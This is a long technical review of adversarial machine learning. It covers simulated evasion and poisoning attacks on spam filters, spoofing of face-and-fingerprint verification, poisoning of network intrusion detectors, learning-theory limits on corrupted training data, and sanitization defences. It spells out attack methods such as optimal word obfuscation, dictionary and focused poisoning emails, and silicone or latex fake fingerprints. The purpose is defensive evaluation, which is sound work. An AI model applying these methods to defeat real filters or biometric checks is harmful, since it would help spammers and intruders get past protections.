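The capability items keep the simulation from overestimating the attacker. Malware has to remain harmful after the attacker disguises it, and some features cannot change independently of one another. An attacker who could change anything would defeat every classifier. A spammer, for example, could get past any filter by sending an ordinary email, but that email would not sell the spammer's product.

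From these assumptions the designer derives the attack strategy, which has three parts: how the class proportions change, what fraction of each class the attacker alters, and how the features of the altered samples change. Biggio and Roli later wrote the whole problem in one line:

D\* ∈ arg max 𝒜(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D)

Here D is the set of samples the attacker starts with, and Φ(D) contains every altered version within the attacker's capability. The attacker's knowledge is θ, and the goal is 𝒜. The attacker picks the version D\* that serves the goal best. The same formula covers poisoning, but calculating 𝒜 then requires retraining the classifier on the altered data, which makes the search much slower.

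### Building the attacked data

The designer now needs training and test sets that look as they would under this attack. Biggio and colleagues start from a model of the data distribution. Let Y be the class, legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and X the features. They add a third variable, A, which is true (T) for samples that the attacker has altered and false (F) for the rest. The model is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

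The three factors match the three parts of the attack strategy. The first gives the class proportions, the second the fraction of each class that the attacker alters, and the third the features of altered and unaltered samples. Within each class, the data are therefore a mixture:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y)

Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption for samples the attacker leaves unaltered by setting p(X|Y, A=F) equal to p_D(X|Y), the distribution of the design data. Training and test data each have their own version of the model. Evasion changes only the test version, while poisoning changes the training version and possibly the test version too. If legitimate mail also drifts, the designer can let the distribution of unaltered samples vary over time.

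The designer first splits the design data into k pairs of training and test sets by cross-validation or bootstrapping, in the usual way. Each set then yields up to four pools of samples: unaltered legitimate, unaltered malicious, altered legitimate and altered malicious. The unaltered pools come straight from the data. To fill the altered pools, the designer runs the simulated attack. Algorithm 1 in the paper then builds an attacked set S of n samples:

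1. Start with S empty.
2. Draw a class y from p(Y).
3. Draw a value a, true or false, from p(A|Y=y).
4. Draw the features x from p(X|Y=y, A=a) if there is a formula for it. Otherwise pick a sample at random from the pool for y and a, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
5. Add (x, y) to S, and return to step 2 until S contains n samples.

Suppose a designer wants a test set of 1,000 emails, half of them spam, in which the attacker has disguised 40% of the spam. The algorithm will produce about 500 legitimate messages, 300 plain spam messages and 200 disguised ones. If the filter catches 95% of the plain spam and 20% of the disguised spam, its true positive rate under this attack is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%.

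If the attack does not change the training data, the designer keeps the original training set and carries out the rest of the evaluation as in ordinary cross-validation.

Some poisoning attacks need a small change to the algorithm. The best poisoning sample often depends on what is already in the training set, including earlier poisoning samples, so the designer cannot prepare a pool of attack samples in advance. For these attacks, the algorithm first draws all the classes and all the values of A, then fills in the unaltered samples, and finally generates the attack samples one at a time.

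Algorithm 1 is ordinary sampling and does not generate attacks. The hard part is filling the altered pools, for which the designer chooses a technique suited to the application, such as the word-adding attacks of 2004 and 2005. Leaving this choice to the designer makes the procedure general, but the result can be no better than the attack chosen.

### Two filters with the same score

A toy example shows what a simulated attack can reveal. Suppose two spam filters check messages for the words "pills", "free", "money", "winner" and "cheap". Every spam message contains all five, and legitimate mail contains none. Each filter computes a linear score with a constant term (bias) of −2 and labels a message spam if the score is zero or more.

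- Filter A has the weights (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), so it looks only for "pills".
- Filter B has the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so it counts all five words equally.

Spam scores 4 − 2 = 2 with filter A and 5 − 2 = 3 with filter B. Legitimate mail scores −2 with both. Both filters will perform perfectly in cross-validation, however many messages the designer collects, so the results give no reason to prefer either.

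The spammer from the attacker model can now obfuscate words, for example by writing "p1lls", so that the filter no longer recognizes them. Neither filter has negative weights, so adding words would not help. As in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer does best to start with the words that matter most to the filter, here those with the largest weights.

Against filter A, the spammer hides "pills" and the score falls from 2 to −2. Against filter B, each hidden word lowers the score by only 1. The filter still blocks the message after three hidden words, when the score is 0, so the spammer has to hide a fourth to lower it to −1 and get the message through.

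Biggio and colleagues plot a classifier's performance against attack strength, the limit placed on the simulated attacker. Biggio and Roli call this plot a security evaluation curve. Here the horizontal axis is the number of words the spammer may hide, and the vertical axis is the share of spam caught. Both filters catch all the spam when no words may be hidden, but filter A's rate drops to zero at one word, while filter B's stays at 100% through three words and drops to zero at four. With real mail the curves usually slope down more gradually, because some messages need more changes than others to get past the filter.

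At zero attack strength, the curve shows the clean performance, so the designer still has the old result along with the new one. The choice of filter depends on how many words spammers can hide and still sell their pills, which the curve does not show. Filter B is better if they can hide between one and three words, but the two filters are equally useless if they can hide four.

The attacker's strategy matters as much as the limit. If the simulated spammer hid one word at random, filter A would still catch 80% of the spam, because four times out of five the hidden word would be one that it ignores. The designer would then underestimate how sharply detection would fall against a competent spammer.

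The simulated attacker should also use the whole allowance. A spammer who hides four words barely gets past filter B, and the designer can stop the message by raising the bias from −2 to −1. If the spammer hides all five, the message scores the same as legitimate mail and no change of threshold will help. Biggio and Roli therefore object to measuring security by the smallest change that fools a classifier. They prefer an attacker who makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, within a given limit.

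In this example filter B's extra security does not reduce its clean performance, because legitimate mail never contains any of the five words. If a charity wrote to its supporters about "free money" advice, filter B would give the message a score of 0 and block it, while filter A would let it through. Biggio and Roli illustrate the same conflict with two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross, so the one that performs better on clean data becomes the worse one as the attack grows stronger. The designer then has to decide how much clean performance to give up for protection against an attack that may never happen.

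### What a simulation can miss

Biggio and colleagues state two limits of their method. The first is that the results depend on the data. A designer who tests filter B under attack on one collection of mail could get a different curve with a different mix of messages.

The second is that the guidance is general. The designer must state how many words a spammer can change, but the attacker model doesn't supply the number. To choose it, the designer needs to know about spammers, just as someone testing a fraud detector needs to know about fraud. In connection with game theory, Biggio and Roli suggest checking whether real attackers behave as the model assumes, and correcting the model if they don't. This is useful here too, and is a natural way to combine the two arms races, since each observed attack can improve the next simulation.

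Roli and colleagues, and Biggio and colleagues in their chapter, concede a third, more fundamental limit: the proactive approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. In 2004, for example, a designer could have tested a text filter against every imaginable misspelling and drawn an accurate curve of its performance. That curve would have been no help two years later, when spammers put the words in images. In their 2017 review, Biggio and Roli still counted such "unknown unknowns" as a primary open problem. They suggested that classifiers should detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, and perhaps ask a person to decide.

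Bad results therefore deserve more trust than good ones. A classifier that fails under a simulated attack has a weakness if a real attacker could carry out that attack, but if it holds up, the designer knows only that this attack did not work, perhaps because it was too weak to test anything.

These limitations don't justify evaluating a classifier on clean data alone. A cross-validation score depends just as much on the data, and it doesn't measure performance under any attack, foreseen or not. The main drawbacks of adding a simulation are that it takes the designer's time and may create false confidence. Biggio and colleagues therefore give strong reasons not to rely on clean performance, but much weaker reasons to call a classifier secure once it has passed the simulation.

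### Proofs as an alternative

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argued that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns what could happen and not only what happens on average. They followed a method from Laskov and Kloft (2009), *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, which is to describe the learner and the attacker's constraints formally, find the optimal attack, and prove an upper bound on what it can achieve.

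The method was applied to a simple intrusion detector. The detector averages past traffic to find a centre and raises an alarm when a new data point lies more than a distance r from that centre. It keeps updating the centre with the traffic it accepts. An attacker can therefore send points that lie just inside the boundary, in the direction of a planned intrusion. Each point moves the centre slightly towards the intrusion, until the detector accepts the intrusion as normal.

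Let D be the distance the centre has moved in that direction after i attack points, in units of r. If the detector starts with n points and never discards any, D is at most ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs about 19n points to move the centre by three radii. But a detector that keeps every point adapts poorly to real changes in traffic. With a fixed window of n points, D can reach i/n, and 3n attack points are enough to move the centre by three radii.

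The outlook improves if the attacker controls only a share v of the incoming traffic. In expectation, each new point then lets the attacker push the centre forward by v/n, while legitimate traffic pulls it back by (1 − v)D/n. The two balance when

D = v / (1 − v)

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. On average, an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 5% of the radius, and one who controls half the traffic can move it by a full radius. The proof assumes that the detector always accepts legitimate traffic, but they derived a similar bound for a detector that rejects some of it and stops learning if false alarms become too frequent.

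The bound covers every strategy open to this attacker, including those nobody has thought of, a guarantee that no simulation can give. But it applies to only one kind of detector and one kind of attack, and it is useful only while v is small. If an attacker rents enough machines to raise v from 5% to 50%, the bound still holds but guarantees little.

Cárdenas and Baras give an example that applies to any detector with known error rates. Suppose that an intrusion detector catches 75% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 50% of normal events. The attacker cannot disguise an intrusion but can choose what share p of events are intrusions. An operator who always follows the detector is wrong with probability 0.5 − 0.25p, which reaches one half when there are no intrusions at all. An operator who ignores it is wrong with probability p. If the operator follows the detector four times out of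 five, at random, and otherwise assumes that nothing is wrong, the probability of error is

0.8 × (0.5 − 0.25p) + 0.2p = 0.4

The terms in p cancel, so the operator is wrong 40% of the time whatever the attacker does. This guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to change the detector's error rates, which evasion attacks try to do. Cárdenas and Baras themselves warn that attackers will begin by violating the designer's assumptions, and they recommend making as few assumptions as possible.

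Biggio and colleagues use simulation because a proof needs a complete mathematical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to develop for a real application. Proofs remain difficult. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reports that methods for proving a classifier's robustness often do not scale well to larger or more realistic models. For most classifiers, then, simulation is the test a designer can run. Where a proven bound on robustness exists, it is better evidence than simulation as long as its assumptions hold.

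### Proposals for the remaining steps

Security evaluation changes the last step of the design cycle, and also changes model selection when the designer uses the evaluation to choose between models. Biggio and colleagues gave a one-page outline for the other steps.

| Part of the cycle | What the attacker might do | Proposal in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Plant samples in the training data | Detect and remove attack samples before training (data sanitization) |
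| Preprocessing | Not discussed | None |
| Feature selection | Disguise the features, or steer the designer towards weak ones | Use features that are hard to manipulate, and judge them by robustness as well as by how well they separate the classes |
| Model selection | Exploit the learning algorithm or the trained classifier | Choose robust algorithms, especially if the designer cannot sanitize the data |
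| Privacy, across all steps | Extract confidential information through the classifier | Use privacy-preserving methods, or randomize some of the classifier's parameters |

For features, they pointed to inexact string matching, which can recognize "che4p" as "cheap", and to biometric systems that check whether a fingerprint or face comes from a living person. For model selection, they pointed to robust statistics, methods that limit how much a few bad samples can influence the result.

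The paper's experiments compare existing classifiers under attack and do not test the suggested sanitization methods, manipulation-resistant features or privacy safeguards. Biggio and colleagues also wrote that model selection is clearly the step most exposed to attack, but gave no evidence for this. The closest thing to a tested design was in an earlier paper, *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011), which used a model of the data under attack to build classifiers for spam filtering and identity verification. In 2014 they described those results as encouraging but preliminary.

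The row for preprocessing should not be empty. In a second paper, *Pattern recognition systems under attack* (2014), the same three researchers reported that an attacker can evade a complex system through trivial flaws in components that involve no learning, such as errors in the code that parses the input.

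## 2014: three experiments in spam filtering, biometrics and intrusion detection

Biggio and colleagues tried their method on a spam filter, an identity check that combines a face with a fingerprint, and a detector of hostile network traffic. The attacks on the first two systems are evasion, and the attack on the third is poisoning.

### Choosing a spam filter

In the first experiment, the designer of a spam filter must choose between two linear classifiers, an SVM and logistic regression, and between using the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 most informative words as features. The messages come from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. Biggio and colleagues trained all eight models on the first 10,000 messages in order of arrival and tested them on the next 10,000. They scored the models by partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10%.

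The simulated spammer is the one from the attacker model in the previous section, who knows the whole filter and can add or disguise up to n_max words in every spam message. The best attack on a message x is the altered message x′ that solves

minimize Σ wᵢxᵢ′, subject to Σ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

In a linear filter, changing word i shifts the score by |wᵢ| whatever happens to the other words, so the spammer should make the largest shifts first:

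1. Sort the words by the absolute value of their weights, largest first.
2. If a word has a negative weight and is missing from the message, add it. If it has a positive weight and is present, disguise it. Otherwise skip it.
3. Stop after n_max changes, or at the end of the list.

This finds the exact optimum without solving the knapsack problem of Dalvi and colleagues, because every change counts equally toward the limit. Adding "linguistics" to the message containing "free" and "money" lowers its score on the toy filter from 1.1 to −0.9, as before. Disguising "free" then lowers the score to −2.1, and disguising "money" lowers it to −3.0. The spammer makes all the changes allowed, even though the first was enough to get past the filter.

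Without an attack, all eight models scored about the same, so a designer who looked only at those scores could have picked any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, but every model's partial AUC reached zero after 30 to 50 changes per message. At that point, no threshold that blocked at most 10% of legitimate mail would have caught any spam.

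The designer should therefore choose logistic regression with 20,000 words. This decision is unusually easy because the extra security doesn't reduce performance when there is no attack, and the same model performs best however many words spammers can change. Biggio and colleagues do not explain why it was the most robust. It may spread its weights over more words, so that each change has less effect, but the SVM with 20,000 words had the same number available and did worse.

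The result is less certain to hold for real spam. It comes from one split of one collection, and the simulation altered feature vectors rather than emails, so nobody checked whether a message with 40 altered words would still work as an advertisement. The simulated spammer also had full knowledge of the filter, which makes the attack stronger than most real ones. A spammer who had to guess the weights would need to make more changes. The ranking of the models might also change, because Lowd and Meek had found that which of two filters was safer depended on whether the attacker could query them. The experiment gives good reason to prefer this model against a well-informed spammer, but it doesn't show which model is best against one who has to guess.

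### Fusing a face and a fingerprint

The second system checks whether people are who they claim to be. It stores a sample of each client's face and fingerprint. When someone later claims to be that client, two programs called matchers compare the new face and fingerprint with the stored ones, and each gives a score that rises with similarity. A fusion rule combines the two scores. Biggio and colleagues used the likelihood ratio, a common rule that accepts the person if

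p(face score, fingerprint score | genuine) / p(face score, fingerprint score | impostor) ≥ t

They assumed that the two scores are independent within each class, so the ratio is the product of a ratio for the face and a ratio for the fingerprint.

Many designers believed that biometric systems that use two traits resist fakes better than systems that use one, because an attacker would have to fake both. The researchers tested this on a public set of scores from the US standards institute NIST. The set covers 517 people, each with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per matcher, or 266,772 impostor attempts in all. The researchers fitted the score distributions on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%.

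The attacker in this experiment knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but knows nothing about the fusion rule, gets no feedback, and can fake only one of the two traits. Making hundreds of fake fingers is slow, so the researchers assumed perfect fakes and replaced the impostor's score for the faked trait with a genuine score of the targeted client.

At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors who present their own face and finger, the biometric system accepted 10% of impostors who used a perfect fake face and about 70% of those who used a perfect fake fingerprint.

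The second trait gave so little protection because the rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of the two scores. Suppose the attacker's fake fingerprint gets a score that is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, while the attacker's own face gets a score that is 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The combined ratio is 10,000 / 20 = 500, so if the threshold t is 100, the attacker gets in. The designer fitted the impostor distribution to people who had faked nothing, and they very rarely get an excellent fingerprint score. Such a score therefore produces a ratio so high that it can outweigh a face that doesn't match.

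Akhtar (2012) explains why the fingerprint mattered more in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from the same group. In the NIST scores, the fingerprint matcher separates genuine users from impostors better than the face matchers do, so an attacker who fakes the fingerprint has only the weaker check left to pass. Akhtar also simulated imperfect fakes by shifting the mean and spread of the impostors' scores part of the way towards those of genuine users. In one pairing of matchers, with the threshold set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors, a shift of little more than 15% in the fingerprint scores let in half the attackers.

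The results support Biggio and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can evade the system by faking a single trait, but not their further conclusion that the system is therefore no more secure than either of its matchers alone. A perfect fake gets the same scores as a genuine user, so a system that checked only fingerprints and accepted 90% of genuine users would also accept 90% of perfect fakes. Checking the face as well lowered this to about 70%. The second check therefore adds some protection, but far less than designers expected, and a bank that had approved the system because of its 0.1% error rate would have good reason to reconsider.

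### Tests with real fakes

Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that assuming perfect fakes might be too pessimistic. The same group had already started to test this assumption using actual fake traits in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012). They confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system, but also found that the worst-case assumption can overstate the danger.

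Volunteers pressed their fingers into a soft mould, and the researchers cast fake fingerprints from it in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate. For fake faces, they showed the camera a photo of the client on a laptop screen or on paper. No public collection contained fakes of both traits from the same people, so Akhtar paired the faces of some volunteers with the fingerprints of others and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives Akhtar's figures for how often the likelihood ratio rule accepted an attacker who faked one trait, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors.

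| Faked trait | Accepted with real fakes | Accepted if fakes were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, latex | 56% | 92% |
| Fingerprint, silicone | 10% | 94% |
| Face, photo much like the stored image | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Face, client's personal photo | 0.08% | 0.13% |

The assumption was too pessimistic for fake fingerprints, especially silicone ones, because a cast does not reproduce every detail that the matcher compares. Silicone fakes still got in a hundred times as often as ordinary impostors. For faces, the assumption was nearly right when the photo resembled the stored image, because showing a picture on a screen adds few flaws that affect the matcher. This made little difference in these systems, because the face matcher was much less accurate than the fingerprint matcher and a fake face alone hardly ever got anyone in.

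A pessimistic assumption about attackers can lead to a worse design. Akhtar also tested a fusion rule that other researchers had built to withstand perfect fakes. In the silicone test, it accepted 9.6% of the fake fingerprints, only slightly fewer than the ordinary rule's 10.0%, but rejected 8.3% of genuine users, compared with 4.6%.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, replaced the perfect fake with a model that designers can adjust:

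fake score = α × (genuine score) + (1 − α) × (impostor score)

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1, and its distribution depends on how the attacker makes the fake. A perfect fake has α = 1. In the real fakes the researchers analysed, the average α ranged from 0.08 for the least convincing group of fingerprints to 0.40 for the most convincing, and from 0.38 to 0.91 for faces. Fakes made by the same technique had similar values across different sensors and matchers, so a designer can reuse the values without making fakes.

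They then tested fusion rules on two newer collections of fakes that they had not used to build the model. At a threshold that rejects 2% of genuine users, the likelihood ratio rule accepted almost no ordinary impostors, but accepted 38% of the fake fingerprints and 3% of the fake faces. The fingerprint weakness found in the 2014 experiment is therefore real, though the acceptance rate is lower than that experiment's 70%. At its most dangerous setting for each trait, the model had predicted 42% for fingerprints, which is close, and 52% for faces, which is far too high for this collection. Across all settings, however, the range of its predictions nearly always included the real results.

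A designer relying on the simulation could still have picked the wrong rule. The researchers compared rules by a weighted average of false acceptance rates, with half the weight on ordinary impostors and a quarter on each kind of fake. In the simulation, an SVM trained on simulated fakes did best, with 14.0%, compared with 17.1% for a simple rule that multiplies the two raw scores. Against the real fakes, the simple rule did better, with 7.1% to the SVM's 9.3%. This gap is small compared with the variation between runs, so choosing the SVM would not have been a serious mistake.

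The success of the simple rule also helps explain the failure in 2014. Raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so even a perfect fingerprint score can't make up for a face score near zero. A likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so one faked trait can outweigh the other. According to Biggio and colleagues, the boundary of the simple rule encloses the genuine users more tightly, while rules without this property tend to enclose the impostors and accept whatever lies outside. Such rules can accept a fake fingerprint with the wrong face because it resembles neither an ordinary impostor nor a genuine user.

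### Poisoning an intrusion detector

The third system learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Its designers train it on traffic collected during operation, which they assume to be normal, and retrain it periodically as traffic changes. An attacker can therefore influence the training data. A second tool, which compares traffic with known intrusions, may filter the collected packets first, so the attacker needs poisoning packets that are harmless by themselves.

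Biggio and colleagues described each packet by a histogram of its contents, that is, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. They used a one-class SVM, which learns from examples of normal traffic only. It gives a new packet x the score

g(x) = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

where the xᵢ are training packets, the aᵢ are weights of zero or more, and ρ is a threshold. A packet that resembles many training packets gets a high score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score is negative. A further parameter, ν, limits the share of training packets that may fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The researchers fixed it at 1%, which left the designer only γ to choose, and they compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 0.01.

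The attacker knows that the detector is a one-class classifier based on byte histograms, but doesn't know its parameters or the rest of the training data. The most effective poisoning packet has the same histogram as the intrusion the attacker plans to carry out later. Such packets are easy to make, because shuffling the bytes of an intrusion destroys its function but leaves its histogram unchanged. In the simulation, the researchers copied the histograms of the intrusions in the test set into the training set instead of building real packets.

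The normal traffic came from about 1.7 million packets that a web server recorded over five days in 2006. The training set contained the first 20,000 packets from the first day. The test set contained the first 20,000 from the second day, along with 205 packets from real intrusions. The researchers then added poisoning samples until they made up half of the training set.

On clean data, γ = 0.5 was slightly better than γ = 0.01, so a conventional evaluation would have favoured it. But its partial AUC dropped sharply as soon as poison entered the training set, and at about 1% poison (some 200 packets) it was already worse than γ = 0.01. With γ = 0.01, performance stayed almost the same until poison exceeded 30% of the training set (about 8,600 packets), and then declined very slowly.

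The reason is the shape of g. For two packets at a squared distance of 10, the kernel is about 0.007 when γ = 0.5 and 0.90 when γ = 0.01. With γ = 0.5, g peaks around single training packets, so a few poison packets far from normal traffic get their own peaks, and the intrusions they imitate fall on those peaks. With γ = 0.01, g is smooth and a packet's score depends on a wide neighbourhood, so the many normal packets determine where g is high and a small group of outliers has little effect. The problem at γ = 0.5 is overfitting, which designers already try to avoid. It did no visible harm here on clean data, but an attacker makes it much more harmful.

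The designer should therefore choose γ = 0.01 and accept slightly worse clean performance, unless an attacker has no realistic way to supply 1% of the training data. Biggio and colleagues compared only two values of γ, which they picked because the contrast was clear. Their experiment shows that choosing γ by clean performance can lead to the wrong setting, but not that it often does.

Copying the test intrusions into the training set is more defensible than it looks, because attackers know their own plans and can prepare poison that matches a future intrusion exactly. It seems the most artificial of the three assumptions because designers normally keep test data out of training. The simulation does favour the attacker in another way, by giving them complete control over the histograms and assuming that every poison packet enters the training set.

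The partial AUC, however, makes the smoother detector look safer than it would be in use. Because ν is 1%, the SVM can leave at most 1% of its training packets outside the boundary. If 30% of them are poison, it has to accept at least 29 of every 30 poison packets, and therefore nearly all the intrusions with the same histograms, whatever the value of γ. The partial AUC doesn't show this because it measures how well the scores rank packets, and with γ = 0.01 most normal packets still scored higher than the intrusions. To benefit from that ranking, the designer would have to reset the threshold using traffic the attacker could not have touched.

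## From 2006: collecting training data that an attacker can alter

Network traffic and email that no attacker could have altered are hard to obtain. After the 2006 taxonomy described poisoning as a class of attack, researchers began to measure its harm and look for remedies. They tried cleaning the data before training and using learning methods that tolerate some bad data, though work in learning theory had already established a limit on what either approach could achieve.

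### A limit that holds for every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), studied a learner that requests labelled examples one at a time. With probability 1 − β it receives a genuine example. With probability β an attacker supplies anything at all, knowing the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. The learner must find a rule that errs on less than a share e of each class. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

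β < e / (1 + e)

For e = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. A designer who wants to guarantee an error rate below 5% must keep the corrupted share of the training data below about 4.8%. Using more data or a better algorithm does not raise this limit.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot distinguish. Suppose most spam and legitimate mail is easy to classify, except for two unusual kinds of message, newsletters and invoices. In the first situation, newsletters make up 5% of spam and invoices make up 5% of legitimate mail. In the second, these are reversed. The attacker in the first situation supplies invoices labelled as spam and newsletters labelled as legitimate. At the limit, 1,000 examples of spam contain about 952 genuine ones, including 48 newsletters, and 48 invoices from the attacker. The counts are the same in the second situation, but the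 invoices are genuine and the newsletters come from the attacker. However the learner classifies newsletters and invoices, it will misclassify 5% of at least one class in at least one situation.

Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker who controls a share β of the training samples can force an error of β/(1 − β), the ratio of corrupted to genuine samples. Kloft and Laskov found the same expression for how far a poisoner can move the centre of an intrusion detector.

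Random mistakes are far less harmful than errors an attacker chooses. If labels flip by chance, many algorithms can still reach any accuracy, given enough data, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The theoretical paper *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the contrast with attacker-chosen errors, which essentially keep the error rate from falling below the share of corrupted data.

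The learner also needs more training examples as β approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that it needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between β and the limit, and d measures how flexible the learner's rules are. Halving Δ quadruples the first term. Kearns and Li showed that with a large enough sample, a rule that disagrees with as few training labels as possible is good enough when β is below e/4 (1.25% for e = 0.05), provided that the learner's set of rules includes the correct one. But finding such a rule may take impractically long.

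Learners trained on only one class can tolerate much less altered data. If the rule to be learned requires a particular subset of n yes-or-no features, the limit is below e/(n − 1). With 101 features and e = 0.05, the limit is below 0.05% of the training data. Most intrusion detectors use other kinds of rule, but many train only on normal traffic.

All these limits are for worst-case data. On a particular collection of mail, a filter may do better than the formula suggests if there are no ambiguous newsletters for an attacker to exploit, or much worse if its algorithm is fragile.

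### Poisoning a spam filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that SpamBayes is fragile even when the attacker can do only what any spammer can. The attacker can send emails with any text in the body, but has little control over the headers and cannot choose the label. The filter later trains on these emails, correctly labelled as spam. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail, either to make the user switch the filter off or to stop a rival's bid from arriving.

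In the *dictionary attack*, each email contains a huge list of ordinary words. SpamBayes scores each word separately. If a word occurs in s of the N_S spam messages and h of the N_H legitimate ones, its score before smoothing is

(s / N_S) / (s / N_S + h / N_H)

Suppose the filter has 5,000 messages of each kind and then trains on 101 attack emails. The score of a word that occurred in 10 legitimate messages and no spam rises from 0 to 0.91, so the filter treats it as a strong sign of spam. The score of a word that occurred in 1,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages rises only from 0.17 to 0.23. Poisoning therefore works on rare words. Any given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but as Huang and colleagues point out, most messages contain several of them.

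The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when a collection of 10,000 emails contained 101 attack emails, about 1%. The attackers' list held the 90,000 most common words in posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. Kearns and Li's formula gives an unavoidable error of about 1% at this level of poisoning, so most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns.

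The figure of 1% understates the attack, though. Nelson and colleagues calculated that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the others together, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text in the training set. A designer who limits attack strength by counting messages would miss this. A cap on message length might have weakened the attack considerably.

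The *focused attack* targets one future message. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain, such as the names of a competitor's products, and puts them into spam. When the attacker sent 300 such emails to a user with 5,000 messages and guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its decision on 60% of the target messages. The attacker therefore does not need to know much of the message, though the percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

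### Testing each message before training on it

The same researchers proposed a form of data sanitization that they called Reject On Negative Impact. Barreno and colleagues describe a refined version, which decides whether to train on a new message as follows:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate quiz set at random from mail the filter already holds.
2. Train one filter on the training set alone and another on the training set plus the new message.
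3. Count how many quiz messages each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat this with other random sets and average the difference.
5. Reject the message if it lowers accuracy far more than ordinary messages do.

To decide what counts as "far more", they measured the effect of 50 ordinary messages and set the cut-off three standard deviations below the median. The table shows the results when attack emails made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. For the focused attack, the percentages cover only the targeted messages.

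| Attack | Legitimate mail accepted without the defence | Accepted with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

The defence rejected every dictionary email, because these emails make the filter less accurate on all legitimate mail, including the legitimate mail in the quiz set. A focused email targets one future message, which may not resemble anything in the quiz set. The defence caught only 7% of focused emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of that message's words, and 25% when the attacker guessed them all.

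The defence also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. This raised the share of spam the filter caught from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some harmless messages are confusing to learn from. Training took roughly a hundred times as long. Barreno and colleagues worried that the defence might reject the first examples of a new type of spam, which are the ones the filter most needs. The defence also starts from mail the filter already holds, and if that mail is poisoned, one more attack email will seem to do little harm.

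### Voting among models from different hours

A quiz set needs labels, and network traffic usually has none. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), used time instead. They assumed that any particular attack appears in the traffic only for short periods, while normal traffic is always there. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Cut a long recording of traffic into slices of, say, three hours, and train a small model of normal traffic on each slice.
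2. Have every model label each packet in a second recording as normal (0) or abnormal (1).
3. Average the labels for each packet, optionally giving more weight to models that trained on more packets.
4. Remove every packet whose average is above a threshold V, and train the final detector on the rest.

An attack in one slice fools the model trained on that slice, but the other models outvote it. The method removes the attack as long as the share of fooled models stays below 1 − V. With V at 0.35, an attacker would have to poison about 65% of the slices.

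Cretu and colleagues tried this on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers. One detector, Anagram, caught none of the attacks in the test traffic when it trained on the raw recording, because it had learned similar attacks in the recording as normal. After the cleaning, it caught all of them, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets. A second detector, Payl, gained less. On the busiest server, its detection rate rose from 0% to 77%, but its false alarms rose from 0.8% to 6.6% of packets. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best detection, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

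They then put one attack into every slice and into the second recording, and Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. A patient attacker can therefore defeat the vote. They proposed that sites exchange models of the traffic each had removed, so that the attacker would have to poison all the sites at the same time. This would certainly make the attack harder, but it depends on organizations being willing to share information about their traffic.

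### Learners that tolerate contamination

Designers can also leave the suspicious data in and limit their influence. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) does this for a detector that monitors traffic volume on every link of a large network. The original detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a measurement lies outside them.

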